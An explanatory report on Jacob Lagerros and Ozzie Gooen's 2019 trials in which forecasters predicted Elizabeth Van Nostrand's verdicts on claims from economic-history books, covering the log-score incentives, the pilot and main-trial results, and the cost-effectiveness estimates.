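# Amplifying generalist research via forecasting: the 2019 experiments of Jacob Lagerros and Ozzie Gooen

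## The idea of predicting a researcher's judgment

In 2019 Jacob Lagerros and Ozzie Gooen ran a few small trials in which groups of people forecast the verdicts of a single researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who checks the factual claims in non-fiction books and publishes what she finds. Forecasters in the main trial read claims from a work of economic history, estimated how credible Van Nostrand would find each one after researching it, and earned money for accurate estimates. She then researched a random selection of the claims. If the forecasts are close to her verdicts on those claims, there is some reason to trust them on the rest, which extends her judgment to more claims than she could research alone. Lagerros and Gooen called this "amplification".

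The trials were motivated by a shortage of careful, trusted judgment. Judging a claim, a paper or a grant proposal carefully takes hours, and few people are trusted enough for others to act on their judgment. Hiring more judges is only a partial solution, because a new judge brings different standards and has no track record with the readers who trusted the old one. In *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, Gooen (2018) wanted groups to be able to evaluate many things in bulk, including the expected value of projects, research papers, quantitative estimates of risk, and important actions that AI systems might carry out. He proposed prediction-augmented evaluation, in which many people predict the judge's verdict on every item and the judge evaluates only a few.

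### Samantha and the hundred papers

Gooen explained the scheme with an invented reviewer, Samantha, who scores research papers for quality from 1 to 10. Many people rely on her scores, but she is thorough and slow, and there are far more papers than she can read. So an organiser gives a group of predictors a month to forecast her score for each paper in a batch of 100. Each forecast is a probability distribution over scores, such as 50% on a 7, 20% each on a 6 and an 8, and 10% spread over the rest. At the end of the month, the organiser picks 10 of the papers at random for Samantha to review. The other 90 are evaluated only by the forecasts. After several batches, outsiders can see how far the forecasts usually fall from Samantha's scores and work out how best to combine the forecasts.

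The draw has to be random so that predictors can't tell which ten papers will count and have a reason to take care over all hundred. Random selection also makes the ten a fair sample, so the size of the errors on them is evidence about the errors on the rest (rough evidence, with only ten papers). An organiser can lower the sampling rate a long way, but this reduces the predictors' expected earnings. A predictor who earns money only on the papers Samantha reviews can expect a tenth of the stated prize per paper when she reviews one in ten, and a hundredth when she reviews one in a hundred. An organiser who adds papers without adding reviews therefore has to raise the prizes in proportion or accept less effort from the predictors.

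Gooen also considered letting the judge, Samantha, look over the forecasts and challenge the most doubtful ones, which would make the best use of her time. But predictors would start guessing which papers she was likely to challenge and neglect the others, which the random draw prevents.

Gooen suggested putting the hours that Samantha saves back into the judging. A reviewer who now spends 4 hours on a paper might spend 40 on each paper drawn. In the example, 100 papers at 4 hours and 10 papers at 40 hours both take 400 hours. He seems to have become less keen on this. In a later note, *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, he considered how to divide a budget between predictors and evaluators, and suspected that there are ways to spend little on the evaluators.

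The predictors are forecasting Samantha's judgment, so a predictor who thinks she is unfair to papers with small samples should forecast the unfair score. The scheme therefore passes her biases on to all hundred papers, and it rewards nobody for telling her that she is wrong. But it makes vague questions usable. Forecasting tournaments normally need questions that some public fact will settle, such as a country's output in a given year. No public fact settles how good a paper is, but a forecast of Samantha's score can be checked once she gives it.

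Gooen distinguished two benefits, which he called "scaling" and "amplification". Scaling meant covering more items than the judge could, and sooner. Amplification meant making the judge faster or better, which might happen if predictors wrote up evidence and arguments for her to read. He saw a danger in amplification, because predictors who learn which arguments Samantha likes can use them to pull her toward their own forecasts. He expected much more from scaling, especially early on. In the 2019 trials, "amplification" instead means extending one evaluator's judgment to more questions by having others predict it, which is mostly what Gooen had called scaling in 2018. This report uses the 2019 meaning from here on.

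### Where the idea came from

Gooen said that others, particularly Paul Christiano and the research organisation Ought, had already considered many parts of the scheme.

Christiano's version of the idea began with a proposal for moderating internet comments. In *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (Christiano, 2016), a trusted moderator rules on a small number of comments, and a machine-learning model uses readers' votes to predict the moderator's rulings on the rest. Participants in a discussion of the proposal on the web forum LessWrong suggested prediction markets and contractors paid for accuracy as alternatives to the model. Using predictions in place of a person's judgment also gives people a reason to manipulate the predictions, and the discussion included one way to do so. An attacker with a handful of fake accounts could post junk that the moderator is sure to hide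 and vote on it in a fixed pattern until the model associates that pattern with hiding. The attacker could then vote in the same pattern on any comment they wanted hidden.

The word "amplification" comes from a more ambitious programme. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, asked how to train an AI system on tasks too hard for any human to demonstrate or grade. Their answer, iterated amplification, runs in a loop:

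1. A human expert receives a hard question and splits it into easier subquestions.
2. Several copies of the AI system answer the subquestions, and the expert combines their answers into one.
3. The system trains to predict what this whole team would answer, so that it comes to do alone roughly what the team did together.
4. The expert starts again with copies of the improved system, and the new team can handle somewhat harder questions.

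The expert's time is scarce here too, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model, a "human predictor", to imitate the expert's decisions about how to split questions and combine answers. This model then generated most of the training data. On five toy problems, the method needed tens of thousands of examples of these decisions, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-written algorithm replaced the human in these experiments, so they don't test whether people can break up real questions this way.

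The human predictor is the part of the loop most similar to Van Nostrand's forecasters. In both cases, a predictor that uses fewer resources than the expert learns to give the answers she would give, and the expert steps in only occasionally. The 2019 trials didn't include the rest of the loop. Nobody split Van Nostrand's questions into subquestions, and no round produced a stronger evaluator to judge the next. Lagerros and Gooen took the name "amplification" because the ideas were similar, and said that their own aim was practical and short-term. What they tested resembles step 3, which people in the field call distillation, more than amplification.

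Ought worked on that step directly in *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a joint project with Owain Evans and others at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The project started from the observation that a considered judgment, such as whether a politician's claim is true or a paper is any good, can take five hours, so collecting enough of them to train a model would take far too long. The plan was to collect many quick guesses and a few slow judgments, and to have a model predict the slow from the quick. For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) gathered about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. After 30 seconds, participants gave a probability that a political statement was true, and they could revise it over the next several minutes while searching the web. In a second task, they compared rough quantities without looking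 anything up.

Evans and colleagues found that slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than they had expected. A more serious problem for predicting a particular person's judgment was that differences between participants were hard to tell from noise. If Alice's considered judgments do not differ from Bob's in any regular way, a model that predicts "Alice" is only predicting what people in general conclude. Similarly, a forecaster in the 2019 trials might have done well by knowing Van Nostrand's habits or simply by knowing some history.

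Ought seems to have inspired the trials, but there is no sign that it helped to run them. Gooen had done some work with the organisation before 2018, and the trials' organisers thanked Evans for helpful discussion.

Robin Hanson, an economist and long-standing advocate of prediction markets, independently proposed a very similar design in *How To Fund Prestige Science*. His post appeared in November 2018, a day after Gooen's, and Gooen said he had not seen it. Hanson thought the way science awards prestige was crude and open to mutual admiration societies. Under his proposal, each scientific paper has a small chance of being reviewed in, say, 30 years. If it is, historians study its influence and rank it against other papers of its time, counting also the influence it would have had if people had paid it more attention. Meanwhile, traders buy and sell assets that pay out according to that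 rank, and only if the review takes place. The market price gives journals and employers a continually updated estimate of the historians' judgment, which they can use now. To check the historians, Hanson suggested that later historians review their verdicts after another 30 years, with perhaps a one-in-three chance of checking any given verdict.

Gooen, though, wanted platforms where people state their forecasts, build up a track record and are paid in some simpler way, rather than a market. In *Conversation on forecasting with Vaniver and Ozzie Gooen*, he complained that prediction markets were "not very legal in the US" and that it was very hard to get traders to work on the right questions.

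### The people, the platform and the money

He spent much of the following year building one. Gooen (2019) announced the platform in *Introducing Foretold.io* in October, when it was still in testing. Foretold was open-source software on which anyone could post a question and forecast the answer. Forecasters could enter a probability distribution of almost any shape, while most other tools accepted only a single probability or a simple curve. Everyone with access to a question could also see its forecasts, whereas Metaculus, a larger forecasting site, hid forecasts at the time. Seeing others' forecasts lets forecasters learn from one another, but it also lets them copy, and twenty forecasts that are influenced by the first two contain less information than twenty independent ones. *Introducing Foretold.io* reports that the project had raised $90,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and had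 spent about $25,000 of it, mostly on programming and design.

Lagerros worked on how to reward forecasters, and in *Foretold scoring* (2019) he published a derivation of the platform's scoring rule and a tutorial on it in the same month. Ben Goldhaber of Parallel Forecast, another forecasting project, worked closely with Gooen. Van Nostrand wrote in *Forecasting Epistemic Spot Checks* that she was experimenting with Parallel Forecast and Foretold together. The Long-Term Future Fund also paid for the trials, as did the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on risks to humanity's survival.

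Van Nostrand supplied the judgments that forecasters tried to predict. In her "epistemic spot checks", a series of blog posts, she investigates a sample of a book's claims to decide how far to trust the whole book. By 2019 she had published more than ten, so forecasters could study her past verdicts before predicting new ones. She also had a reputation for reliability among the readers Lagerros and Gooen had in mind. Spot checks already rely on sampling, and the trials added a second layer of it.

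### Credences, distributions and the log score

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. For example, someone who thinks that Britain's laws before industrialisation were probably more favourable to industry than continental Europe's might give that claim a credence of 70%.

Two people can both have a credence of 70% but differ in how much they expect more research to change it. One has read widely on the subject and expects to stay between 65% and 75% however much more they read. The other has made a quick guess and thinks ten hours in a library could take them down to 30% or up to 95%. A distribution over a credence shows this difference by assigning probabilities to the values, from 0% to 100%, where the person's credence might settle after more research. Van Nostrand gave distributions of this kind in the trials, and the forecasters tried to predict them.

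The organisers graded forecasts with a version of the log score, which in its simplest form is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The highest possible score is 0, and there is no lower limit. With logarithms to base 2, which fit the figures published for the trials, a forecaster who gave the actual outcome 100% scores 0, one who gave it 50% scores −1, and one who gave it 5% scores about −4.3.

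The reason for using a logarithm is that it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that a claim has a 70% chance of proving true. If they report 70%, they score −0.51 when it does and −1.74 when it does not, and the average, weighted by their own 70% and 30%, is −0.88. Suppose they exaggerate and report 90%. They now score −0.15 when they are right and −3.32 when they are wrong, for an average of −1.10. Shading the report down toward 50% lowers the average too. In general, someone who believes q and reports p expects

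q · log₂(p) + (1 − q) · log₂(1 − p),

and this is highest when p equals q.

The same rule applies to distributions. If the scale from 0% to 100% is cut into ten equal bands, the forecaster divides their probability among them. A forecaster with no idea puts 10% on each band and scores −3.3 wherever the answer falls. A more confident one who puts 91% on one band and 1% on each of the others scores −0.14 if that band is right and −6.6 if it is wrong. Foretold used smooth curves instead of bands, so its scores do not translate exactly into simple probabilities, but the penalty for misplaced confidence is just as steep. A forecaster who knows little can therefore outscore a better-informed but overconfident one by spreading their probability more widely.

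## How the trials were run, step by step

### Two pilots on ancient Rome

Around August 2019, Lagerros and Gooen ran two small pilots with Van Nostrand to catch easy mistakes before the main trial. The first used *The Fate of Rome*, in which Kyle Harper blames climate change and disease for the empire's collapse. The second used *The Fall of Rome*, in which Bryan Ward-Perkins treats the collapse as mainly a military failure. Forecasters put about a tenth as much effort into the pilots as into the main trial, and their combined forecasts predicted Van Nostrand's verdicts poorly. After the second pilot, she thought the forecasts had been useful or not depending on how one weighted the questions.

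Some of the trouble came from the questions. For the first pilot, Van Nostrand wrote some precisely and others loosely to test how much ambiguity was workable, and she turned out to have allowed too much. One question was whether Roman cities had a "very high" burden of disease. She expected to settle it in two minutes, but she could not decide where "high" ended and "very high" began, or whether diseases of malnutrition counted, and she gave a range from 60% to 90%. Even a forecaster who knew the medical history of Rome thoroughly might not know how she would interpret the question.

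She also misread one of Harper's claims. Harper wrote that Rome's population grew mainly because of high fertility, not because fewer people were dying. Van Nostrand asked forecasters whether growth came from falling death rates rather than higher fertility, and her own answer was 80% to 100%. She noticed the mistake only when she wrote up the results. She pointed out that the two claims are not quite opposites, because hers was about why growth varied over Rome's history. Still, a forecaster who checked Harper's book and believed it would probably have forecast a low number and scored badly.

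In the second pilot, Van Nostrand had three hours for judging and spent between 10 and 45 minutes on each question. She left five claims unjudged and published the forecasters' predictions of what she would have said about them, which is how the scheme is supposed to work. Several predictions were too vague to be much help. For example, the predicted range for whether the Romans chose to cede control of Gaul to Germanic tribes, rather than losing it in war, was 28.5% to 85.6%.

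Lagerros and Gooen ran three rounds with Van Nostrand. The first two were pilots, and their forecasts were poor. The pilots should be counted, but they are weak evidence against the idea because so little forecasting effort went into them. The third round had much more forecasting effort and twice the judging time, so comparing it with the pilots can't show which change mattered.

### Claims, weights and first guesses

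The main trial used David Landes's *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of why the Industrial Revolution happened when and where it did. Lagerros and Gooen chose the period because they thought it might hold lessons for future upheavals on the same scale. Van Nostrand read the book, which she did not like, and picked ten claims from it. She added an eleventh about the book's overall reliability. Some claims were plain statements, such as that Britain's laws were more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. Others concerned a quantity, such as the average French wage before the Industrial Revolution as a percentage of the British one. Forecasts were due by 27 October 2019.

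She then rated each claim's importance to Landes's argument from 1 to 10. The ratings affected how much a good forecast was worth, and Lagerros and Gooen wanted to see whether forecasters would work harder on the more important claims.

Van Nostrand also spent three minutes on each claim making a first estimate, which the organisers called her prior. They used it as a baseline, because forecasters who can't improve on the evaluator's own quick guess are no use to her. This baseline is easy to beat, though, and a careless prior would make the forecasters look better than they were. Van Nostrand entered her priors on Foretold as the first prediction on each question, where everyone could see them. This gave forecasters useful information about her views, but may also have kept them too close to her first guess when it was wrong.

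### Forecasting her verdicts

Nineteen people made forecasts over a few weeks, spending as much time as they liked. Lagerros and Gooen had recruited these "network-adjacent" forecasters, as they called them, through other forecasting platforms and events connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Some were very able forecasters, while others had less experience but were competent with numbers. The organisers later repeated the exercise with paid online crowdworkers, a comparison they had not originally planned.

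Forecasters had to predict the distribution Van Nostrand would give for a claim after roughly 45 minutes of research. Her distribution showed where she expected her credence to settle after ten hours of research. So a forecaster who was certain that British law favoured industry still had to estimate how much of the evidence she would find in 45 minutes, and how unsure she would remain. Using her 45-minute view saved judging time, but a quick verdict depends more on which sources she happens to open first, and no forecaster can predict that. Gooen later conceded that participants could easily confuse predicting her distribution with predicting the credence at its centre.

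Few people have practice in drawing distributions, and the log score penalises those who draw them too narrowly. Lagerros and Gooen concluded afterwards that forecasters would have done better to average their forecasts with a flat distribution over the whole scale. The forecaster in the earlier example, who puts 91% on one band out of ten and 1% on each of the others, scores −0.14 if right and −6.6 if wrong. Averaging this forecast with a flat one leaves 50.5% on the favoured band and 5.5% on each of the others, which changes the scores to −0.99 and −4.2. This improves the expected score if the favoured band is wrong more than about one time in four.

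The forecasters also wrote comments explaining their reasoning, and they could see the running aggregate, the average of everyone's distributions. Many found it natural to copy the aggregate and adjust it a little, so the developers added a shortcut that let forecasters mix it with their own forecasts. This saved time but made the forecasts somewhat less independent.

### Judging eight of the ten claims

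Van Nostrand numbered the ten claims in a document and used Google's random number generator to choose eight to research. Forecasters had to trust that the draw was fair. For a larger trial, Lagerros and Gooen suggested using a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers anyone can check afterwards.

Van Nostrand began with a briefing made from the forecasters' comments. The organisers wanted her to benefit from the forecasters' research without being swayed by their conclusions, so they kept the sources and facts and cut the probabilities and opinions. For example, one forecaster thought the claim about British law was more likely true than not, because the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had limited the arbitrary power of the monarchy and strengthened the merchants. The briefing kept the two events and their effects but left out the forecaster's verdict.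 The remaining facts still favoured one side, so the briefing could still influence her judgment.

Van Nostrand had six hours for the eight claims, an average of 45 minutes each, and could divide the time as she liked. In *Epistemic Spot Check*, her account of the trial, she wrote that she stopped after an hour on several claims while still very unsure, because narrowing her range would have taken much longer. This was a sensible use of her time, but it meant that forecasters also had to predict which claims she would give up on, since her uncertainty was part of the answer they were trying to match.

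After Van Nostrand settled on an answer, which the organisers called the resolution, she could read the full comments and forecasts and change her mind. This gave the forecasters a chance to correct her, but it was also risky, because any change toward their forecasts would have improved their scores. She ended up making no changes.

The organisers then checked how reliable Van Nostrand's judgements were. She drew two of the eight claims at random and researched each for another three hours, to see how well she had predicted her own later view. This extra research took as long as all the original judging. For the other six claims, she waited a week, reread her notes and gave new resolutions, to see whether she would give the same numbers for the same beliefs.

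Lagerros and Gooen thought the results showed that Van Nostrand was highly consistent and reliable, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. As she wrote in *Epistemic Spot Check*, the two questions drawn were the ones that stood to gain least from more time, both fairly strict factual questions with limited material to read. Almost any careful researcher would look consistent on those. The second check tested only the last step of her work, turning notes into numbers, so it could not show whether she would reach the same view if she redid the research from scratch, or whether another good researcher would agree with her.

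### Paying forecasters for beating the aggregate

Each forecaster received a fixed sum for taking part and a larger bonus that depended on how far their forecasts outscored the aggregate. The organisers had advertised prizes of up to $65 a question.

The log score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning it rewards honest reports. Witkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that paying forecasters their scores is rare outside experimental laboratories. Most real forecasting contests rank people by score instead. A prize for first place tempts forecasters to gamble, since coming second may pay no better than coming last.

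If the organiser pays forecasters for the difference between their score and the aggregate's, someone who copies the aggregate earns no bonus, and someone who improves on it earns more the better their information is. Honest forecasting is still the best strategy, as long as forecasters can't affect the score that the organiser subtracts.

Suppose, for example, that the aggregate gives a yes-or-no claim a 50% chance of being true, and a forecaster believes the chance is 70%. A forecaster who reports a probability p scores log₂(p / 0.5) if the claim is true and log₂((1 − p) / 0.5) if it is false. The averages below weight these two outcomes by the forecaster's own belief, 70% true and 30% false.

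| Forecast reported | Gain if true | Gain if false | Average gain | Average if losses cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | −0.74 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.85 | −2.32 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 1.00 | unlimited loss | unlimited loss | 0.70 |

This arrangement is close to a prediction market. In a market scoring rule, each forecaster earns the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one before it. The intermediate scores cancel out, so the organiser's total payout on a question is the last forecast's score minus the first's. If the first forecast is 50%, the payout cannot exceed 1 point, however many people take part.

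The same payments arise if an automated market maker sells shares that pay 1 when the claim proves true. It sets its prices by a formula for the total that traders have paid, up to a constant, once they hold y "yes" shares and n "no" shares:

C = b · ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

The constant b sets the size of the market, and setting it to 1/ln 2, about 1.44, matches base-2 scores. The price of a "yes" share starts at 0.50 and rises as people buy. Our forecaster, who believes 70%, buys until the price reaches 0.70, which takes 1.222 shares and costs 0.737 in total. If the claim is true, the shares pay 1.222, for a profit of 0.485, and if it is false, the forecaster loses the 0.737. These are the gains and losses in the 70% row of the table. The trial's rule differed because it compared forecasters with an average of many forecasts, not just with the previous one.

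### Could forecasters exploit the payments?

After Lagerros and Gooen published their results, a commenter objected that the forecasters, unlike market traders, apparently could not lose money. If so, they could make extreme forecasts for the chance of a large payout without risking a loss. The organisers replied that the log score is a proper scoring rule, so overconfident answers should not raise expected earnings.

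The table shows that the reply depends on charging people for their losses. If they are charged, exaggerating from 70% to 90% turns an expected gain of 0.12 into an expected loss of 0.10. If they aren't, the same exaggeration raises the expected payment from 0.34 to 0.59, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.70. Even a forecaster who knows nothing, and thinks the claim is 50% likely, can report 100% and expect 0.50, which is more than the 0.34 the informed forecaster expects from reporting honestly.

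A fixed payment solves this only if forecasters can lose it. Suppose the forecaster who believes 70% has 2 points at stake on the question. Reporting 100% gains 1 point with a 70% chance and loses 2 with a 30% chance, for an average gain of 0.10, slightly less than the average from reporting 70%. But the trial's forecasters received their fixed sum just for taking part, so a bad forecast could reduce only the bonus they had earned on other questions. Someone with no bonus to lose had an incentive to gamble.

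The objection is sound in principle, and the organisers accepted much of it. They said that the system as a whole was not perfectly proper, and that it worked because they could choose the participants and exclude anyone who abused it. They also observed that the people who won the most money had generally submitted thoughtful distributions. That is reassuring about these 19 people, but it doesn't help on an open platform, where strangers could sign up for the fixed sum or use fake accounts to worsen the aggregate forecast and then beat it. For that case, the organisers suggested making new users build up a record of good forecasts before they earned anything.

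They were more troubled that the rule discourages people from sharing what they know. Suppose the forecaster who believes 70% posts a good argument and the aggregate moves from 50% to 65%. If the organiser measures the bonus against the new aggregate, the expected gain falls from 0.12 to 0.01. Each forecaster therefore does better by keeping quiet, which leaves the others to repeat the same research. Several participants wrote detailed comments anyway, perhaps because they knew Van Nostrand would see them. They explained their own reasoning in these comments but did not discuss one another's. Lagerros and Gooen planned to replace the rule with one that rewarded collaboration.

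Staying silent is especially awkward for a forecaster who has evidence that Van Nostrand would not find in 45 minutes. Van Nostrand will resolve the claim without that evidence, so forecasting the truth earns nothing. The forecaster can post the evidence to get it into her briefing, but then every rival sees it too. A market on a public event doesn't have this problem, because the event settles the question whether or not anyone shares their evidence.

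Paying forecasters to improve on the aggregate also draws them to questions where they think the aggregate is badly wrong. A forecaster who studies a claim for an hour and concludes that the aggregate is right has produced useful information but earns no bonus. Higher pay for important claims helps, because it can make even a small correction worthwhile.

The organisers doubled the payments after seeing the results, because the original scheme had proved too harsh. This was too late to affect the forecasts. If the forecasters had known about it in advance, they might have put in more effort, but doubling every bonus would not have changed which forecast was best to report.

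### What the random draw does

The random draw keeps forecasters from saving their effort for the claims that count, and it also preserves the incentive to be honest. If she has an 80% chance of judging each claim, the expected gain from honesty in the example shrinks from 0.12 to 0.095, and the expected loss from exaggeration shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. Any other probability would shrink both in the same proportion, so honesty would still be the better choice.

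To maintain forecasters' incentive to put in effort, the organisers would have to raise prizes as the share of judged claims falls. The top prize was $65 with eight claims in ten judged. It would have to be $520 with one in ten judged, and $5,200 with one in a hundred. Forecasters may not treat a 1% chance of $5,200 as equal to an 80% chance of $65, even though both are worth $52 on average.

The expected prize money per claim stays the same under this arrangement, so forecasting 100 claims would cost about ten times as much in prizes as forecasting ten, while Van Nostrand could still spend only six hours judging. Lagerros and Gooen described this as moving the bottleneck from a few trusted researchers to prize money and competent forecasters. Money may not be enough, though, because the organisers noticed that forecasters chose questions mostly by how interesting they were and only secondarily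 by the payout.

The trial could not test any of this, because Van Nostrand judged eight of the ten claims, leaving the forecasts to stand in for her judgment on only two. Forecasters had good reason to expect that any given claim would count, so they had little reason to skimp on one. It is unclear whether they would take the same care if she judged one claim in a hundred. This matters a great deal because the scheme saves little of her time unless she can leave most claims unjudged.

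## How accurate the forecasts were and what they cost

In the main trial, the combined forecasts of the 19 network-adjacent forecasters came close to Van Nostrand's verdicts. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports that they had an average log score of −0.5, compared with about −4 for both Van Nostrand's three-minute priors and the online crowdworkers' combined forecasts.

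With base-2 logarithms, a forecaster who gives the actual outcome a 71% chance scores −0.5, and one who gives it about a 6% chance scores −4. So on a typical claim, the network-adjacent forecasters gave her eventual conclusion about eleven times the probability it had under her priors.

These conversions are rough because both the forecasts and the verdicts were distributions. One common way to score a forecast against a distribution is to divide the forecast's probability for each value by the verdict's, take the logarithm, and average the results, weighted by the verdict's probabilities. A perfect match scores 0, as it did on Foretold. Suppose Van Nostrand spreads her verdict evenly between 60% and 90%. A forecast spread evenly over 42 points, including all 30 of hers, scores −0.5. A forecaster who knows nothing and spreads probability evenly from 0% to 100% scores −1.7.

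On a verdict like that, a score of −4 is much worse than a forecaster would get by admitting ignorance and spreading probability evenly. A forecaster can score that badly only by putting almost no probability on much of the range she chose. If the trial's verdicts were about this wide, her priors were very easy to beat, since even an evenly spread forecast would have scored better.

### A small sample and an uneven comparison

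The scores come from only eight judged claims, and one very bad forecast can account for much of an average log score. For example, if seven claims scored −2 and one scored −18, the average would be −4.

Lagerros and Gooen also plotted 95% confidence intervals around the two groups' average scores, and the intervals overlapped for about 80% to 90% of the run. Their published graph uses narrower bands of one standard error, which make the groups look further apart.

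The overlap is weaker evidence against a difference than it sounds. Both aggregates started from Van Nostrand's priors, so they were bound to overlap early on. The intervals also don't account for both groups having forecast the same claims, and the network-adjacent forecasters did better on all eight. If the two groups were equally good and the claims were independent, there would be a 1 in 256 chance of this happening. But the claims weren't really independent, since a group that makes its distributions too narrow will score worse on all of them.

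So the network-adjacent forecasters probably did do better, but the trial can't show why. The organisers decided to recruit the crowdworkers only after the main trial had ended, and the two groups worked under different conditions:

| | Network-adjacent forecasters | Online crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Average log score | −0.5 | About −4 |
| Knew that Van Nostrand would judge | Yes | No |
| Pay | Fixed sum, plus a bonus for beating the aggregate | About $15 an hour, plus $35 for the top three |
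| Effort | More | Less |

The crowdworkers did not know whose verdicts they were predicting, so they could not study Van Nostrand's earlier ones. None of them used the custom distributions that let a forecaster hedge by leaving some probability far from their best guess, probably because they were short of time and found the tool difficult. Only the top three received a bonus, which encourages people to gamble. Any of these factors could have lowered their scores, regardless of their ability.

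Both groups found the same claims hard, in the same order. This may be because some of Van Nostrand's verdicts would have surprised anyone, or because both groups stayed too close to her priors where those were bad. Lagerros and Gooen found no correlation between how hard a claim was to forecast and how important Van Nostrand had rated it, but with eight claims they could have detected only a strong one.

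### Most of the gain came from two forecasts

Among the network-adjacent forecasters, most of the improvement on her priors came from the first two forecasts on each claim. Lagerros and Gooen measured each new forecast by the fraction of the remaining distance to a perfect score that it removed, so moving the aggregate from −4 to −2 counted the same as moving it from −1 to −0.5. Later forecasts still added little, even though this measure did not penalize them for starting closer to a perfect score.

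They offered three possible explanations. The first person to forecast on most claims was also one of the best forecasters in the trial. Later forecasters could see the aggregate and may have stayed too close to it. Finally, most of the benefit may have come from making an overconfident prior less confident, and averaging two or three distributions is enough to do that.

If the last explanation is right, the forecasters' knowledge mattered less than the scores suggest. In the earlier example of a verdict spread between 60% and 90%, averaging a prior that scores −4 with a flat distribution raises its score to at least −2.7, and this requires no knowledge of history. The organisers concluded that forecasters should have hedged in this way.

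Widening probably does not explain all of the gain, however. Averaging the crowdworkers' forecasts should also have widened the distribution, yet their forecasts never reliably improved on the priors. The network-adjacent forecasters seem to have also placed their probability more accurately. Scoring a widened copy of each prior would show how much of the gain came from knowledge.

### The benefit-cost ratio

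Lagerros and Gooen designed the trial to test whether forecasters could do this job competently, not to measure cost-effectiveness. When the forecasts turned out well, they estimated cost-effectiveness anyway. They divided the forecasters' information gain, as a share of Van Nostrand's, by the forecasters' cost, as a share of hers. A ratio above 1 means the forecasters provided more information for the same money than she did.

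To measure information gain, they assumed that she was unbiased and treated the mean of her verdict as the true answer. The notebook *amplification effectiveness* (2019) takes three distributions for each claim, which are her prior, the final aggregate and her verdict. The calculation scores all three against that mean and weights the scores by the claim's importance. The forecasters' share of the gain is then

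(aggregate's score − prior's score) / (verdict's score − prior's score).

Suppose the mean falls in a band that had a probability of 5% under her prior, 24% under the aggregate and 30% under her verdict. The gain from the prior to the verdict is log₂(30/5), or 2.58. The gain from the prior to the aggregate is log₂(24/5), or 2.26, which is 88% of the gain from her research.

In the trial, a final aggregate forecast cost 120% as much as having Van Nostrand judge the claim. Lagerros and Gooen gave the forecasts' benefit-cost ratio, relative to hers, as 73% in one place and 72% in another. Multiplying that ratio by the relative cost puts the forecasters' information gain at about 87% of hers. Since the forecasts provided less information at a higher cost, having Van Nostrand judge claims was better value as long as she had time.

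The 87% depends heavily on how poor her priors were. If her prior in the example had given the right band 15% instead of 5%, her research would have gained 1 and the forecasters 0.68. Their share would drop from 88% to 68%, and the benefit-cost ratio to 57%, even with the same forecasts and verdict.

A commenter on the results raised a different problem, which was that the measure uses only the mean of Van Nostrand's distribution, although the organisers had asked forecasters to predict the whole distribution. It therefore rewards forecasters for concentrating probability around the mean even if she was still very unsure. An aggregate that gave the band 40% would get credit for 116% of her information gain, despite being more confident than she was. The commenter would have preferred to measure how well the two distributions agreed. Gooen replied that for cost-effectiveness he cared about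 how close each side came to the correct value.

The cost estimate is at least as uncertain. Lagerros and Gooen surveyed the participants afterwards and tried to count the hourly value of their time and its wider altruistic value. They estimated that forecasters spent an average of 30 minutes per claim, with a 90% range of 10 to 70 minutes. Van Nostrand averaged 45 minutes. If everyone's time were worth the same, 120% of her cost would pay for 54 minutes per claim, enough for fewer than two forecasters at 30 minutes each. All 19 would have needed nine and a half hours. Either many forecasters skipped many claims, or the model used a far lower value for their time than for hers, or her cost included more than the 45 minutes.

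The estimate also leaves out the time the organisers spent designing and running the trial. For a one-off trial with ten claims, this could easily have been the largest cost. This time would matter less if the organisers reused the same software and procedures for thousands of claims, but someone would still have to write good questions for each book, which the organisers found slow and difficult.

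However, the trial probably used too many forecasters. If ten people forecast each claim at equal cost and the first two supplied half of the information gain, stopping after two would have given about 44% of Van Nostrand's gain for 24% of her cost, or 1.8 times her ratio of gain to cost. This assumes that an organiser can get the best people to go first, as happened on most claims in the trial.

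Lagerros and Gooen argued that forecasting can be worthwhile even at a ratio below 1, because forecasters can work in parallel and get through more questions than one evaluator has time for. The forecasters' research may also speed up the evaluator's. Van Nostrand thought it had saved her between nothing and an hour per question, but her notes weren't detailed enough to estimate an average.

### Why the crowdworkers' value was negative

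The crowdworkers' information gain was negative, which means their aggregate gave the mean of Van Nostrand's verdict less probability than her prior did. Yet their average log score was very slightly better than the prior's. Lagerros and Gooen weren't certain why, but suspected that the crowdworkers were worse at finding the middle of her distribution and sometimes better at matching its spread.

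Suppose, for example, that Van Nostrand divides her verdict equally among three adjacent bands. Her prior had put 30% on the middle band and 1% on each of the other two, while the crowdworkers put 20% on the middle band and 2% on each of the others. The crowdworkers' forecast is worse than her prior if judged only by the middle band, but it improves the score from −3.4 to −3.0 under the scoring rule described earlier, which uses the whole verdict.

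One reader asked whether a reliably wrong crowd could still be useful, since one could bet against it. Gooen thought there was barely any chance of that. Some poor predictors in finance make systematic errors that a better predictor can exploit, but he saw no reason to expect the same here.

### What agreement with the evaluator is worth

A good score in this trial means that the forecasters agreed with Van Nostrand, and they may have caused some of that agreement themselves. The facts in her briefing came from their comments, so the comments may have moved her verdicts toward predictions she had not yet seen. Lagerros and Gooen recognised this risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy. To find out how serious it was, they considered repeating the trial on questions with known answers, without showing her the comments.

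The briefings also make the comparison between the groups less fair. The crowdworkers joined after the main trial ended, so their comments could not have influenced her verdicts, and they were predicting the conclusions of someone who had read the other group's research.

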